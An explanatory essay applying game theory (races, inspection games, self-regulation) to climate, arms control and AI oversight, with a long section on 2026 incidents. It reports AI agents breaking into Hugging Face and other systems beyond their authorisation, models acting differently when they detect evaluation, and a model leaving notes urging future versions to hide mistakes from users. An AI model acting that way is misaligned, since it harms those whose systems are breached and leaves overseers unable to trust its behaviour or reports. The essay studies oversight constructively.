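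Better negotiators might not have saved the climate treaty. Cutting greenhouse gases costs far more than replacing CFCs did, and few countries would gain from doing it alone. Trade restrictions are also harder to design, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from making each traded product. The European Union has since begun charging importers for the emissions from making a few goods, such as steel and cement. His objection therefore looks too strong for simple materials, but it still applies to complex products such as cars.

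The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach, letting each government set its own target with no penalty for missing it, and nearly every country joined. This is the kind of treaty Barrett had described, in which all countries take part but free ride by promising little. The United States has left it twice, both times under Donald Trump.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a third design, a climate club. As *Earth stewardship* explains it, members would give each other trade benefits that non-members could not get, and a country could join by adopting climate-friendly policies. Nordhaus suggested that members charge a flat tariff on everything they import from outsiders, which avoids calculating the emissions behind each product. The club has the same tipping point as the trade example above. A few small countries can't do much harm to outsiders by taxing those outsiders'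 exports, so large economies would have to start the club. They would also have to accept retaliation and a conflict with world trade rules, which generally forbid such discrimination. Montreal's restrictions may have broken the same rules, but Barrett noted that no country had complained.

### Races

Overfishing and pollution do damage gradually. In a race, whoever gets ahead may also gain a lasting advantage, which makes holding back more dangerous. For example, two developers of a risky technology might each have to choose between slowing down to make it safe and racing to finish first. The table shows one developer's payoffs in two versions of this choice.

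| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Persuading one developer that the other will hold back doesn't help, because that only makes racing more attractive. The coalition game is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players.

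The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each is tempted to run after a passing hare. In the AI version, a developer prefers to slow down as long as its rival does too. With these payoffs, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. An overseer in a stag hunt may only have to show each side what the other is doing, while in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to punish a side that doesn't slow down.

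A stag hunt can still fail, especially with more players. If a developer has five rivals and each is 85% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five slow down is only 44%. Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes failure more likely. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments in which groups paid into a common pot to avoid a simulated disaster. The results suggest that people may cooperate to stay short of a dangerous threshold only if they know where it is to within about 10 to 30%.

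*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works well and a 30% chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

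A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams, each has fewer such cases, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when capability runs from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1.

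| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm here because it lets teams judge when risks are worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival will cut safety to stay in front, whereas a leader with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

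Neither result always holds. In one case, enmity is 0.5, each team knows only its own capability, and capability ranges from 0 to 5, so skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Going from two teams to five then reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Making capabilities public can also be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version.

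The model isn't based on data. It also reduces a long development process to a single choice and assumes that a bitter enemy would see a disaster as no worse than losing. Still, it gives a reason to design an overseer carefully, because inspectors who publish how close each developer is to a breakthrough might speed up the race. They could instead check developers' precautions and keep what they learn about capabilities confidential, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

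### Which game governments and AI developers are playing

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and 16 other countries called on governments to explore an international institution for frontier AI. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability levels. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

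The obvious explanation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants other countries' developers to be careful but its own to stay ahead. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so on this reading the 20 signatories are asking for restraint that would require them to give up relatively little, and the country with the most to give up refused.

But Trump's words also fit the simpler explanation that his government does not want mutual restraint. If it thinks the United States does better in a race than if everyone slows down, a treaty would offer no shared gain. Before the incidents of 2026, Anton Leicht similarly argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that people who design AI treaties treat the problem as one of coordination when the great powers have no incentive to agree. The United States can regulate its own developers without anyone's help,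 and verification would require it to open closely guarded secrets to outsiders. He compared this with the naval arms race after the First World War, which stopped in 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships.

Some of the developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Also in September, Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Players in a stag hunt would offer to slow down if others did, but so might players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would be just as happy to see their rivals slow down. Anthropic promised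 to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to match that. Neither promise settles whether either company would hold back if it were sure that its rivals had. Some companies have paused work by themselves, which is better evidence that they sometimes prefer caution to speed, at least for a few weeks.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI, and the American side announced a channel for reporting incidents. Two rivals can want such a channel in any of the three situations, since neither gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel does fit one of Leicht's predictions, that governments would cooperate narrowly and only after something had gone wrong. He gave cyber attacks as a possible trigger, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

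The American position may also depend on who holds power in Washington. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that the European Union renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had contributed to the result. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, saw a chance to discuss the matter with Congress but said it would take time. If voters can change what the American government wants, its refusal is better evidence of its current leaders' views than of the country's lasting interests.

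Barrett's theory is in one respect more encouraging about AI than about climate change. In his model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, however much they stand to gain from it, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers. But the result assumes that the two countries keep meeting indefinitely and can see when the other cheats. If one of them could win the race outright, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the other would have no later chance to retaliate. Cheating may also be harder to detect, because training runs, unlike emissions, leave no trace in the air that scientists can measure.

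Other states would find it hard to copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Advanced computing hardware is the obvious thing to withhold from a country that stays out, but Leicht notes that the United States controls much of the supply chain. Smaller powers fear losing access to American chips and models more than the Americans fear losing access to theirs. Europe can threaten to close its market to developers that break its rules, but it would lose their products too.

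A good substitute would change the payoffs more peacefully. CFCs became much easier to ban once manufacturers had something else to put in refrigerators. Canada is putting $150 million into work by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on a safer kind of AI. If he or anyone else built a system that was safer and nearly as useful, developers would lose much less by restraining themselves, and some governments might require such systems without waiting for a treaty.

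## What overseers are not shown

Once the parties have joined, an overseer has to find out what they are doing. It can rarely watch everyone all the time, so it has to decide how often to look, and the parties have to guess when it will. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher modelled inspections under an arms control treaty.

On a single day, the factory on the river saves 20 by dumping its waste if no inspector comes, and loses 60 if one does. An inspection costs the river authority 5 and always catches dumping in time to prevent the damage. Undetected dumping costs the authority 50.

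| | Factory complies | Factory dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | Authority −5, factory 0 | Authority −5, factory −60 |
| Authority stays away | Authority 0, factory 0 | Authority −50, factory +20 |

Neither the factory nor the authority can settle on one choice. If the factory always complied, the authority would stop paying for inspections. The factory would then start dumping, and the authority would resume inspections. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, and each mixes its choices in the proportion that leaves the other indifferent between its options, because a side with a clear best choice would make it every day.

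The factory gains b from undetected dumping and loses c if it is caught. An inspection costs the authority k, and the authority loses L if it misses dumping. If the authority inspects with probability p, the factory earns (1 − p)b − pc on average by dumping and zero by complying. These are equal when p is b/(b + c), or 20/80 = 25%. If the factory dumps with probability q, the authority loses qL on average by not inspecting. This equals the cost of an inspection when q is k/L, or 5/50 = 10%.

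Now suppose the towns triple the factory's loss from 60 to 180. The inspection rate falls to 20/200 = 10%, but the factory still dumps on 10% of days. The heavier penalty deters the factory at first, but once it stops dumping, inspections are a waste of money, so the authority cuts them until dumping is tempting again. The share of days with undetected dumping rises from 7.5% to 9%, and the extra damage exactly cancels what the authority saves on inspections.

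The rate of dumping depends only on the inspector's own costs. If inspections cost half as much, the factory dumps on 5% of days instead of 10%. L is the inspector's own loss, which may be much smaller than the public's. An official who would suffer only mild embarrassment, worth 10, would tolerate dumping on half of all days.

### When heavier penalties do help

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the same result and notes that it assumes perfectly rational players who randomise on purpose. Few factories or inspectorates behave that way. A manager who reads about a huge fine may stop dumping without working out that inspections are about to become rarer.

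The result also fails when the inspector can commit to a policy in advance, as Bernhard von Stengel explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). Suppose the authority announces that it will inspect on a random 25% of days, and everyone believes it. The factory can no longer gain by dumping, so it complies, and the authority's average cost falls from 5 a day to 1.25. A heavier penalty now helps, because with a loss of 180 the authority only needs to inspect on 10% of days. But it must keep the dates secret and continue inspecting even after years of finding nothing, when a finance ministry is most likely to cut the authority's budget.

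Inspections can also miss violations, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for this by giving each inspection only some chance of catching one. In the river example, if that chance is 50%, the authority has to inspect twice as often, on half of all days, and the factory dumps twice as often, on 20% of days. If the chance is only 20%, even daily inspections don't deter the factory, because dumping still earns it 4 a day on average. Raising the factory's loss when caught to more than 80 would make dumping unprofitable again. But if the factory can hide its dumping completely, no penalty will deter it.

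### Hidden sites and rigged tests

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, mostly inspected what governments declared. Its inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and accounted for the declared reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency the power to search anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

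The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can sign on top of their existing inspection agreements. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and inspectors still need some idea of where to look. In 1993 the IAEA, drawing partly on American satellite images, demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

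The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no system of verification, so no inspectors checked whether the Soviet Union was complying. Negotiators later tried to add such a system and failed. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that keep its official texts), secretly expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found this explanation plausible in the 1980s, but after he was able to work in the city, he and his colleagues showed in 1994 that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain and President Boris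 Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

Volkswagen let regulators test its diesel cars as often as they liked, but the cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory tests, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2014, engineers from West Virginia University published measurements taken on the road with portable equipment. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted what the software did in September 2015, when regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

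These deceptions came to light through a war, a defector and a test that the software didn't recognise. More frequent inspections of the usual kind would not have exposed any of them. Air samples similarly revealed the illegal production of CFC-11.

### What AI developers know, and when

People outside the AI companies have to rely heavily on what the companies tell them. Most details about the technology and its risks have come from the developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They found some promising methods, such as collecting conversations that users publish and watching for unusual traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most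 capable models. But many of the most revealing records, including the companies' internal logs, are private, so outsiders can't use public information alone to detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence.

Their report came out in June 2026, and a real case followed within weeks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, carrying out over 17,000 separate actions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. So for a week after the attack ended, OpenAI couldn't report its agents' role because it didn't know about it.

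Other incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions another case, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme. The total number of incidents is disputed. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

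The inspection game assumes that the inspected party knows whether it has broken the rules. A factory manager knows what is in the tanks, but an AI developer may be running thousands of agents whose actions nobody has reviewed. This makes penalties less effective, since a company can't be deterred from something it hasn't noticed. And if a developer has to report only what it discovers, it may prefer not to look very hard.

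Tests can also mislead overseers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, as it was with Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer may be as misled as the regulator.

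Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives the people monitoring them a chance to spot bad intentions. In 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and researchers from several AI companies warned that new training methods could make this written reasoning less informative or eliminate it. According to Uuk, the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide mistakes from users.

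### Asking the companies

The European Union demands more information than most governments do. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, have outside experts test their models, and monitor them after release. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules in August 2026. AP reported that the office was adding 38 staff and that the Commission can interview company employees during an investigation.

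In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Both replied, but on 6 November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

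A duty to report therefore does little good unless developers also have to keep proper records and search them. Even then, the Commission has limited means of checking what they report. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power itself.

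Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during that research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies within weeks, while the Commission said it had so far only requested information.

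### Asking the staff

Employees can tell an overseer where to look, as the Soviet defector did. The EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work in AI, and developers have their own channels. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, and its policy bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. In January 2026 the whistleblowing group AIWI judged the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

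In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the firings made staff less willing to talk to outsiders, whatever the reason for them. A right to report to government agencies may also do little for someone who wants to raise a doubt with a private evaluator before it becomes a formal complaint.

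### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Until then, outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

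Evaluators also had to rely on what developers wrote about themselves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions. Even such limited access can be useful. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

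Anthropic has since come closer to its promise. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November OpenAI granted access to four organisations on narrower terms. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine its tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will examine the internal workings of its models. Apollo Research will look for signs that models are working against their developers. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

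| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI has to be told before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | No prior approval | Independent conclusions, but claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |
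| What the company can remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not because it is unfavourable |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read Slack, where its employees talk to each other. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly abandoning his promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short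 of what Altman pledged, which seems right. The rule on talks with staff is especially restrictive, because what an employee mentions in passing is often hardest to prove independently. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. From August to October, it studied internal data and interviewed staff under an arrangement that predated Amodei's promise. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section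 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race gives his argument some support, since publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and the public can't tell how much of the missing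 evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable. A second body with no stake in the company, such as a government agency, could review the full evidence and say whether the redactions were justified.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic was paying for the work and already had a joint business with. Even full access may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if the evaluators' findings don't influence decisions about development.

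In von Stengel's model, an inspector does well by committing to keep coming back, but none of these evaluators can make that commitment alone. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, and OpenAI can decide whether another team follows, because the White House accord it cites in support of the programme is voluntary.

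## Self-regulation, and auditors paid by those they audit

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there because the companies invited them. Much oversight of AI developers works this way, with the developer making a promise and then either checking its own conduct or hiring someone to check it.

### Why a firm might restrain itself

The factory on the river might clean up without being ordered to, because a court could make it pay for the damage, customers could stop buying, employees could leave, or the government could step in if it does nothing. These motives can be strong, but they fail under fairly ordinary conditions.

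Liability fails when a firm can't pay for the damage it causes. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose the factory stores solvent in an old tank that has a 1% chance each year of bursting and doing 10,000 of damage. A safer tank would cost 50 a year. The expected damage is 100 a year, so the safer tank is worth buying. But if the owners have only 1,000 to lose, their own expected loss is 10 a year, and they will keep the old tank.

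*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives other reasons why firms take too little care, including races for market share, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout. He argues that market pressure helps most when accidents are small or hurt the firm's own customers, and least when a catastrophe hurts outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the insurance he recommends, but this part of his argument is standard economics.

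Reputation gives firms less reason to behave well when outsiders can't tell them apart. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. A good reputation then becomes a public good within the industry, and each firm would like the others to maintain it.

Industry codes are linked to fear of regulation. In a study of American trade associations, Jennifer Nash found that they imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A firm that mainly wants to keep regulators away needs only to look safe, which may cost less than being safe, and it can relax its efforts once the threat of regulation has passed.

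### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it made compulsory for its members.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Firms were to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

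King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme worked without sanctions. They used the emissions figures that American plants have had to report to the EPA since 1987, which include years before and after the programme began. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms. About 130 of these firms were members of the programme in 1990 and about 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group.

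Members were larger than non-members and made different products, so comparing raw emissions totals would have been misleading. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

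Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. The study found no evidence that the programme helped, but it doesn't establish that the programme did harm.

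Other explanations remain possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have improved in ways the emissions data don't capture, such as preparing for accidents.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group the programme would have looked like a success. But non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing public attention to them.

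They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The industry's own inspection body could report its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, which competed less with each other, so the regulator's involvement may not fully explain the success. King later concluded, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

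### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

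Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company met more than two of the three indicators, and even if the other five companies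 had all met two, the average would be only 21%.

A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, so it may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company that describes its security in detail may help attackers. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images partly because half of them didn't make models that produce either.

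The scores also don't measure how safe a company is. OpenAI scored highest, and about a year and a half after the cut-off its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues can't tell how much of what the companies did would have happened without the commitments, the same problem that made treaty compliance hard to interpret. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them and require companies to report publicly on what they did.

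AI companies continue to sign voluntary commitments. Global News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere have endorsed a French-led declaration, which Canada, Japan and several other governments also support. It provides for early warnings of serious incidents and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. But the declaration is non-binding, and law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

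### OpenAI's board

OpenAI once had an unusually powerful internal overseer, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was on his way back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want him back. The directors also lost support by refusing to explain their decision in any detail.

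Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with the board's decision to remove Altman. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information and misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. In either case, the board had the legal power to remove him but depended on staff and an investor who could make the decision too damaging to uphold. Employees often push AI companies to be more cautious, but here they used their power to reverse the board's decision.

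OpenAI kept at least one of its safety promises poorly. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. Outside pressure later produced more durable commitments. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt the release of a model.

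### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of restraint, a 2023 policy under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and less careful ones carry on, the most advanced models may end up in worse hands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader can be completely safe without losing the race only when it is far enough ahead. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead does least in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead. It needed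 no one's permission to drop the original promise, which shows how little a voluntary commitment binds a company once its circumstances change.

Six months later, Anthropic did pause some of its work. After its models' break-ins came to light, it stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack:

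- In August it said that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- In September it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.
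- It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions cost the companies real money, and no regulator had ordered them, so they count against the view that AI companies will never slow down for safety. But each pause followed an incident or a failed test, so they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do about a danger that had not yet embarrassed them. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

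Outside pressure was growing at the same time, so the companies' motives are hard to separate. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Commercial caution would also explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and knowingly releasing one would invite lawsuits. The episodes show that companies can stop quickly when they want to, but the companies decided for themselves when the danger justified a pause and when it was safe to resume.

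### Who hires the auditor

An outside auditor could make a company's promises more believable, but a lot depends on how the auditor gets the job. In most markets the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, and decides whether to rehire it.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 10 a year from the factory and would keep it as a client for five years by filing clean reports. Reporting that the factory is breaking the rules would therefore cost the auditor 50. If the penalty for a false report is 200, a purely self-interested auditor will lie unless the chance of being caught is more than 25%. If the river authority assigned auditors instead, an honest report would cost the auditor no future business, and a much smaller chance of being caught would be enough to deter lying. Some chance would still be necessary, because an auditor can save money by staying at home and making up the readings.

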